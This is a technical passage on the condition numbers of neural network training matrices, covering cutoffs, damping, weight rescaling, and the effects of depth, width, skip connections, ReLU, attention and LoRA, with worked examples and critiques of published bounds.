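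Each term is also the fraction of the full Gauss-Newton step that a damped step takes along the corresponding eigenvector. But the sum of the terms, the effective dimension, does not measure how fast gradient descent converges. If the eigenvalue 100 grew to 10,000, the effective dimension would barely change, while gradient descent would need a step size 100 times smaller.

Lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the effective dimension only from 2.9 to 3.5, but it raises the damped condition number from 1,001 to 100,001.

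### The choice of cutoff

The pseudo-condition number depends on which eigenvalues count as zero. With a cutoff of 0.01, the example's eigenvalue of 0.001 counts as zero, so the smallest remaining eigenvalue is 1 and the pseudo-condition number falls from 100,000 to 100/1 = 100.

Arithmetic precision can make the same difference. NumPy's default cutoff is proportional to machine precision. For the example, it is about 0.0012 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2 × 10⁻¹² in 64-bit arithmetic, so the same matrix has a pseudo-condition number of 100 in 32-bit and 100,000 in 64-bit. It helps to compute the singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, instead of the eigenvalues themselves. In the example, the largest singular value is only 316 times the smallest nonzero one, a ratio that 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

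A cutoff relative to the largest eigenvalue also limits the pseudo-condition number, so a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ keeps it from exceeding 100,000. *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025) tracked the same measure, which it called the effective condition number, for layers in a compressed format called tensor trains. It rose to about 10¹³ within about 20 training iterations and reached 10¹⁴, while the rank fell. Under NumPy's 64-bit rule, the measure cannot exceed about 5 × 10¹³ for a matrix with 100 rows. Values this large may therefore depend as much on the precision of the arithmetic as on the network.

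Zhao and colleagues examined how the pseudo-condition number depends on the estimated rank in a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 20 units. It hardly depended on the rank at initialisation, but was very sensitive to it after 100 epochs of training. The recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues are a harder case because their eigenvalues fall smoothly over nine orders of magnitude. Any cutoff within that range has an eigenvalue just above it, so the pseudo-condition number is close to the inverse of the relative cutoff.

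Two kinds of cutoff are easier to defend. For deep linear networks, theory gives the rank r of G, so one can use the r-th largest eigenvalue as the smallest nonzero one. For other networks, one can base the threshold on the length of training and set it to λₘₐₓ/(2T) for T steps. In the example, this is 0.005 for 10,000 steps and 0.0005 for 100,000 steps, which gives pseudo-condition numbers of 100 and 100,000. The shorter run has the smaller number because its threshold excludes the eigenvalue 0.001, and the run makes hardly any progress along the corresponding eigenvector.

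### A jump at zero

Suppose the eigenvalue 0.001 shrinks while the others stay the same. The pseudo-condition number is 10⁶ when the eigenvalue is 10⁻⁴ and 10⁸ when it is 10⁻⁶, but drops to 100 when it is exactly zero. Two nearly identical matrices can therefore have very different pseudo-condition numbers. Treating eigenvalues below a cutoff as zero only moves the jump to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01, an eigenvalue of 0.0101 gives 9,900 and an eigenvalue of 0.0099 gives 100.

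The jump is real if training can run forever. Gradient descent eventually removes the error left by any positive eigenvalue, but the time this takes grows without limit as the eigenvalue shrinks. An eigenvalue of exactly zero leaves no error to remove. In a run of fixed length, however, the loss changes smoothly with the eigenvalue. The damped condition number and the effective dimension also change smoothly, so they are better for comparing networks or following one network during training.

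### Where the error lies

On a quadratic loss, the excess over the minimum after t steps of gradient descent is

½ Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ²(1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ

where cᵢ is the starting distance from the minimum along eigenvector i. The pseudo-condition number contains the eigenvalues but none of the distances.

If every distance in the example is 1, the excess loss starts at 55.5. With step size 0.01, it falls to about 0.0005 after 500 steps, a more than 100,000-fold reduction. The distance along the slowest direction has barely changed, but that direction never contributed more than 0.0005 to the loss. If the distance along it is 1,000 instead, that direction contributes 500 to the starting loss of 555.5, and 495 remains after 500 steps. The pseudo-condition number is 100,000 in both cases, but it describes how the loss falls only in the second.

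A worst-case bound has to allow for an error that lies entirely in the slowest direction. *Halting Time is Predictable for Large Models* (2020) points out that worst-case bounds also depend on the starting distance to the minimum, which the smallest eigenvalue can make very large. Average-case analysis assumes a distribution for the starting errors and predicts the whole convergence curve from the spectrum. The weakness of average-case analysis is that the errors of a partly trained network are not random, because training has already removed most of the error from the steep directions.

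### Rescaling the weights

Rescaling the weights can change the pseudo-condition number even when the network's function stays the same. Suppose two ReLU neurons, each with one input weight w and one output weight a, each process a different training example with input 1. Then JJᵀ has one nonzero eigenvalue per neuron, w² + a². If all four weights are 1, both eigenvalues are 2 and the pseudo-condition number is 1. Multiplying one neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the eigenvalues become 100.01 and 2, and the pseudo-condition number rises to about 50.

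This is a fair objection to using the number as a property of the function that a network computes. The number is still relevant to gradient descent, which does slow down because the neuron with large weights forces a step size that is too small for the other neuron.

Liu and colleagues bound the effect of such changes on the tangent kernel. If a reparameterisation rescales every direction in weight space by at least a factor ρ, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least ρ² times its old value. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the smallest eigenvalue can fall and the largest can grow by at most a factor of 100 each, so the condition number can grow by up to a factor of 10,000. Adam rescales each coordinate during training, so its speed depends on the spectrum of G after that rescaling rather than before it.

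### Why the measure suits G better than H

The Hessian H of the network abx with a = b has eigenvalues 3ab − 1 and 1 − ab when the target is 1. As training approaches the minimum, the second eigenvalue goes to zero:

| ab | Pseudo-condition number of H | Pseudo-condition number of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 197 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 19,997 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Convergence is fast throughout because the gradient never points along the eigenvector with the vanishing eigenvalue. The condition number computed from H nevertheless grows without limit on the way to the minimum, where the correct value is 1. The condition number computed from G is 1 at every point.

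Negative eigenvalues also complicate measures of conditioning. *Challenges in Training PINNs* (2024), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, divides the largest eigenvalue magnitude of H by the smallest. This treats eigenvalues of −0.01 and 0.01 the same, although gradient descent moves away from a maximum along the first direction and towards a minimum along the second.

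Zhao and colleagues mention that, in simple settings, bounds for G and for the functional Hessian combine into a bound for H. Their general inequality for the sum of two matrices does not hold if one of them has negative eigenvalues. For example, at (1, 0.5) in the two-parameter network, it gives an upper bound of (1.25 + 0.5)/0.5 = 3.5 on the condition number of H, but the eigenvalues of H are 1 and 0.25, so its condition number is 4.

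### Choosing a measure

For the 100 × 100 example, the suitable measures and their values are:

| Question | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How long does gradient descent take to remove the error in every direction it can train? | Pseudo-condition number of G | 100,000 |
| How well conditioned are the directions that 10,000 steps can train? | The same, with cutoff λₘₐₓ/(2T) | 100 |
| Can gradient descent fit any labels, and at what guaranteed rate? | Ratio of Liu and colleagues | 100,000 for four equations, infinite for more |
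| How hard is it to train with an L2 penalty or to solve a damped system? | Damped condition number, δ = 0.1 | 1,001 |
| How many damped Gauss-Newton steps does training need? | Ratio of the values λ/(λ + δ) | 101 |
| How many single-example steps replace one full-batch step? | Trace over largest eigenvalue | 1.11 |
| How many directions do the data determine? | Effective dimension, δ = 0.1 | 2.9 |

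Only some of these measures are practical to compute for large networks. The Lanczos algorithm finds the largest eigenvalue quickly, and products of the matrix with random vectors give an estimate of the trace. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can estimate the effective dimension if δ is not too small compared with the largest eigenvalue, because λ/(λ + δ) then varies smoothly enough with λ. The pseudo-condition number requires the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which lies in the part of the spectrum that these methods resolve worst. It is therefore practical mainly for small networks, small training sets and architectures whose rank is known from theory.

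## How depth, width, skip connections and data affect conditioning

For deep linear networks, Zhao and colleagues derive a bound that separates the effect of the data from the effect of the weights, using a small matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues as G. The bound assumes squared loss and takes the weights as given, so it holds at any point in training but cannot predict which weights training will reach. Their experiments, mostly on randomly initialized networks, also include network designs outside the theory.

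### A bound for deep linear networks

Take the network Wₕ⋯W₂W₁x with d₀ inputs and K outputs. As before, Aₗ is the product of the matrices after layer l, and Bₗ is the product of those before it. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. The small matrix is

Ĝ = Σₗ AₗAₗᵀ ⊗ C^½BₗᵀBₗC^½

It has one term per layer. Write s_max and s_min for the largest and smallest singular values of a matrix. The bound then takes three steps:

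1. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of its factors' eigenvalues. Those of the l-th term therefore lie between λₘᵢₙ(C)·s_min(Aₗ)²s_min(Bₗ)² and λₘₐₓ(C)·s_max(Aₗ)²s_max(Bₗ)².
2. By Weyl's inequalities, the largest eigenvalue of a sum of symmetric matrices is at most the sum of their largest eigenvalues, and the smallest is at least the sum of their smallest.
3. Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives

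κ(G) ≤ κ(C) · [Σₗ s_max(Aₗ)²s_max(Bₗ)²] / [Σₗ s_min(Aₗ)²s_min(Bₗ)²]

The second factor is a weighted average of κ(Aₗ)²κ(Bₗ)² over the layers l, where κ is now s_max/s_min and each layer's weight is its share of the denominator.

Zhao and colleagues assume that every hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output. For generic weights and inputs, this makes Ĝ full-rank, but the first layer's term alone does so if no hidden layer is narrower than the output. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs therefore also has an invertible Ĝ.

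### Why the average matters

A simpler bound would replace the weighted average with the largest ratio of any layer. To see how much this loses, take one hidden layer, 196 inputs, ten outputs and whitened data, which means that C is the identity. The starting weights are Gaussian, with variance 1/196 in W₁ and one over the hidden width in W₂, as in the analysis of Zhao and colleagues. Random-matrix theory gives the approximate singular values:

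| Hidden width | Weighted average | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8.8 | 89 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 3,100 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

At width 300, the squared singular values of W₁ range from 0.056 to 5.0, a ratio of 89, and those of W₂ range from 0.67 to 1.40, a ratio of 2.1. W₁ has the larger ratio because its smallest singular value is tiny, which is also why it gets only 8% of the weight.

In deep networks, the gap between the largest ratio and the weighted average becomes very large. Zhao and colleagues found that κ(Bₗ)² grows exponentially with l while the smallest singular value of Bₗ shrinks exponentially, so the largest ratios get the smallest weights. Across 20 random initialisations on whitened MNIST, the largest ratio was far too big to be informative, but the weighted average stayed close to the measured condition number. It also stayed close throughout 5,000 epochs of training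 a three-layer network.

### Depth, width and data

Zhao and colleagues found that the condition number at initialisation grew roughly with the square of the depth when the width was fixed. It grew more slowly when they widened the hidden layers in proportion to the depth, and with a large enough ratio of width to depth, it fell as the network got deeper.

Random-matrix theory suggests why extra width can offset the effect of extra depth on conditioning. Each wide Gaussian layer of width m increases the variance of the squared singular values of the product of weight matrices, relative to their squared mean, by about d₀/m. After ten layers with d₀ = 196 and m = 300, this relative variance is about 6.5, and doubling both depth and width leaves it unchanged.

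The data affect conditioning through κ(C). Two uncorrelated input features with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 100 give κ(C) = 10,000. As the width grows, the weighted average approaches 1, so the condition number of G approaches κ(C). Changing the width or the random starting weights then cannot compensate for badly scaled inputs. Whitening the CIFAR-10 images clearly lowered the measured condition number of linear networks with 3,100 hidden units.

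Batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values over a minibatch, has a similar effect inside the network. Zhao and colleagues added it to a linear network with one hidden layer, using 1,000 unwhitened greyscale CIFAR-10 images of 64 pixels each. The condition number at initialisation fell clearly, and wider networks were still better conditioned than narrower ones. Zhao and colleagues give no bound for this case.

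They also say the bound extends straightforwardly to convolutional layers, because a convolution is multiplication by a matrix with repeated entries. Writing the convolution this way gives the right function but not the right G, because the bound treats each matrix entry as a separate parameter, whereas a filter weight appears in many entries. In their test of a two-layer linear convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images, larger filters improved the conditioning, but more filters made it worse, although one might expect them to act like extra width.

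### Pruned networks

Networks with most of their weights removed are hard to train from scratch. Zhao and colleagues removed the smallest weights in each layer of a ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network with skip connections, before training it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The more weights they removed, the more slowly the training loss fell and the higher the condition number of G. They saw the same pattern in a deeper ResNet, a small vision transformer, a VGG network and a fully connected network.

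The effect arises partly because removing a parameter deletes a column of J, which can lower the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, including the smallest, but never raise them. But setting weights to zero also changes the remaining columns, and the largest eigenvalue can fall too, so the condition number need not rise. The experiment shows that poor conditioning and slow training occur together in pruned networks, but it does not separate conditioning from other effects of pruning, such as weaker signals reaching the later layers.

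### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, this replaces Wₗ with Wₗ + βI, where β is the strength of the connection, and the bound still holds with this replacement. Zhao and colleagues argue that skip connections improve the bound because they add β to every singular value. For example, if a layer's singular values are 2 and 0.1, β = 1 would reduce their ratio from 20 to 3/1.1 ≈ 2.7.

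That step is wrong in general. It uses the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ and replaces W + βI with U(S + βI)Vᵀ. The second expression equals W + βUVᵀ, so the step requires UVᵀ = I, which means that W is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and −1 has condition number 1, but adding the identity gives entries 2 and 0, and the condition number becomes infinite.

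The argument also assumes that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match, which is not true of the independent random weights in the paper's measurements. It compares only the bounds based on the largest ratio, and the paper's experiments show that these bounds are uninformative.

A weaker statement holds for every W. The singular values of W + βI lie between β − s_max(W) and β + s_max(W), so when the weights are small compared with β, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is close to 1. With s_max = 0.1 and β = 1, the ratio is at most 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22. But a square Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance one over its width has s_max of about 2, so this bound does not cover the experiments with β = 1 either.

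The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof. On whitened MNIST and CIFAR-10, linear networks with β = 1 had lower condition numbers at initialisation than the same networks without skip connections. Setting β to 1/depth or 1/√depth lowered them less.

Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, reach a similar conclusion for ReLU networks of infinite width. Their result concerns the kernel that describes training only the last layer. After rescaling, such a kernel has 1 on its diagonal. If every other entry equals b, its condition number for n examples is

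1 + nb/(1 − b)

As a network gets deeper, its last layer represents different inputs more and more alike, so their similarity b approaches 1. In a simplified matrix with ones on the diagonal and b everywhere else, 100 examples give a condition number of 901 at b = 0.9 and 9,901 at b = 0.99. Barzilai and colleagues prove that this condition number, which is a lower bound for that of the real matrix, grows without limit as depth increases, with or without skip connections. Beyond some depth, it is smaller with skip connections. In practice that depth was about two layers, and the real condition numbers followed the lower bounds closely.

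Skip connections can also be too strong. Barzilai and colleagues also show that if the layers' own contributions shrink quickly enough with depth, relative to the skip connections, the tangent kernel converges to that of a linear model. The kernel's conditioning then matches that of the data, but the network loses the advantages of depth.

### ReLU and the tangent kernel

Zhao and colleagues use JJᵀ to bound the condition number for networks with one hidden layer and a Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. Their lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is the sum of two terms. The first contains the square of the slope (10⁻⁴ for a slope of 0.01) and is zero if there are more examples than input dimensions. The second is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the examples' hidden activations,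 and it is zero if there are fewer hidden units than examples.

Zhao and colleagues found that the condition number at initialisation rose with width on 500 whitened MNIST images, the opposite of the linear case. But in another of their experiments, wider ReLU networks were better conditioned and trained faster on 1,000 MNIST images. They do not explain the difference.

A result about the tangent kernel offers a clue. Chaoyue Liu and Like Hui, in *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023), compare infinitely wide ReLU networks at initialisation with linear ones. For a linear network of any depth, the condition number of the tangent kernel is that of the Gram matrix, the matrix of inner products between the inputs. They prove that a ReLU lowers it in two cases:

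- one hidden layer and any dataset, if only the hidden weights are trained
- any number of hidden layers, if the dataset consists of two inputs separated by a small angle

In the second case, L hidden layers turn the cosine between the inputs, cos θ, into a cosine of about (1 − Lθ/2π) cos θ between the corresponding gradients. For two inputs of equal length and a cosine c between their gradients, the condition number is (1 + c)/(1 − c). With θ = 0.01 radians, or about half a degree, this gives:

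| Network and trained weights | Condition number |
|---|---|
| Linear, any depth, all weights | 40,000 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer, output weights only | 40,100 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer, hidden weights only | 620 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer, all weights | 1,200 |
| ReLU, five hidden layers, all weights | 250 |
| ReLU, ten hidden layers, all weights | 120 |

All of the improvement comes from training the hidden weights. Two similar inputs activate slightly different sets of neurons, which changes the gradient for the hidden weights much more than it changes the activations.

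Different initialisations may explain the conflicting results on width. The Leaky ReLU experiment used Kaiming initialisation, which gives each layer's weights a variance inversely proportional to the layer's number of inputs. As width increases, the output weights' contribution to JJᵀ grows in proportion, while the hidden weights' contribution stays the same size. A wider network therefore moves towards the badly conditioned case in the second row of the table. The ReLU experiment used Xavier initialisation, which keeps the output weights' contribution smaller than the hidden weights' at every width, as long as there are fewer outputs than inputs. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

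Liu and Hui also measured networks with 512 units per layer and up to ten hidden layers, on four image and speech datasets and one artificial dataset. ReLU networks were always better conditioned than linear ones, and deeper ReLU networks were better conditioned than shallower ones. On the artificial dataset, the ReLU networks were bound to be better conditioned than the linear one, because the data are 2,000 points in five dimensions, so their Gram matrix has rank at most 5 and an infinite ordinary condition number. Deeper ReLU networks also trained faster on MNIST, FashionMNIST and speech data when each depth used its best learning rate. These runs used cross-entropy, whereas the convergence theory behind the comparison assumes squared loss.

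### The limit of great depth

Liu and Hui suggest that the condition number approaches 1 as the depth goes to infinity. In the conference version of the paper, Liu, Bi and colleagues (2025) say that the angle between the gradients of any two inputs approaches a fixed value. The condition number would approach 1 only if that value were a right angle, which it is not.

In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) derive the infinite-width kernel for activations of the form as + b|s|, which include the ReLU and the Leaky ReLU. Their formulas imply a limiting cosine of 1/4. For n inputs of equal length, the condition number approaches 1 + n/3, which is about 334 for 1,000 inputs.

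The activation function affects only how fast the kernel approaches this limit. Terjék and González-Sánchez show that the rate depends on b²/(a² + b²), which is 0 for a linear network, ½ for the ReLU and 1 for the absolute value. The ratio is 0.49 for a Leaky ReLU with slope 0.01, so at infinite width it should behave almost exactly like a ReLU.

In this limit, the kernel no longer distinguishes similar inputs from dissimilar ones, so every new input gets the same prediction. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz describe a related conflict in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). If the starting weights are large enough for small differences between inputs to grow from layer to layer, deeper networks are easier to train but generalise worse. If the starting weights are small, deeper networks are harder to train but can still generalise.

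Depth improves conditioning in these kernel results but worsens it in the linear networks of Zhao and colleagues, because the kernel results take the width to infinity before increasing the depth. The order matters in practice. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) found that, with large starting weights, only networks with a depth-to-width ratio near zero train as the infinite-width theory predicts. At larger ratios, the kernel varies between random starts and changes considerably during training.

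### The smallest eigenvalue at finite width

The convergence guarantee of Liu, Zhu and Belkin requires the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel to be positive. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) proves such bounds for deep ReLU networks of finite width. Their result requires one layer to have roughly as many neurons as there are training examples, while the other layers can be almost any size. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that layer would need about 50,000 neurons, far more than usual.

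Sunada, Yamasaki and Maki (2026), in *Training-Free Determination of Network Width via Neural Tangent Kernel*, report that the eigenvalue strongly influences the test loss of wide but finite networks. They compute a measure from it at initialisation to estimate how wide a network needs to be.

### Attention and low-rank layers

Zhao and colleagues leave transformers to future work. Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance*, bound the condition number of a single self-attention layer's Jacobian by a sum of two terms, the first of which contains the condition numbers of the query, key and value matrices. To lower that term, they add a fixed matrix with 10 on its diagonal to each of these matrices.

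The softmax derivative has the same form as the matrix Mᵢ for cross-entropy, so it is always singular. Its condition number appears in the first term of the bound, which makes the bound infinite for every attention layer. Defining the condition number with the smallest nonzero singular value makes the bound finite, but the proof then fails because the condition number of a product can exceed the product of the condition numbers.

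The second gap resembles the one in the skip-connection argument. Saratchandran and Lucey claim that adding λ to the diagonal of a matrix lowers its condition number if λ is at least 2 and

(s_max + λ)/(λ − s_min) ≤ s_max/s_min

The diagonal matrix with entries −2 and −0.1 meets this condition for λ = 2, since 4/1.9 is less than 20. But adding 2 to its diagonal makes it singular, with entries 0 and 1.9. The claim holds if s_max replaces s_min on the left and λ exceeds s_max. A λ of 10 therefore works for any matrix whose singular values are small compared with 10.

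Across five training runs of a vision transformer on ImageNet, the added matrices raised the average smallest singular value of the query, key and value matrices and lowered the average condition number of the attention Jacobians throughout training. Accuracy also improved. But each Jacobian describes one layer's output, so these measurements do not give the condition number of G for the whole network. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) uses the same kind of bound to motivate initializing the three matrices with low condition numbers, without adding a permanent correction.

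*Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives bounds on the size of the Hessian for complete transformers, including layer normalisation. These bounds limit the largest eigenvalue but give no lower bound on the smallest nonzero one.

*Balanced LoRA* (2026) has a bound for layers too narrow to meet the width condition of Zhao and colleagues. LoRA fine-tunes a large model by adding a product AB of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. At a perfect fit, and with the exact zeros left out, the conditioning of G is at most that of the problem with the product AB as its variable, times

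(s_max(A)² + s_max(B)²) / min(s_min(A)², s_min(B)²)

where s_min is the smallest nonzero singular value. If all the nonzero singular values of A and B are 1, this factor is 2. Multiplying A by 3 and dividing B by 3 leaves the model unchanged but raises the factor to 82.
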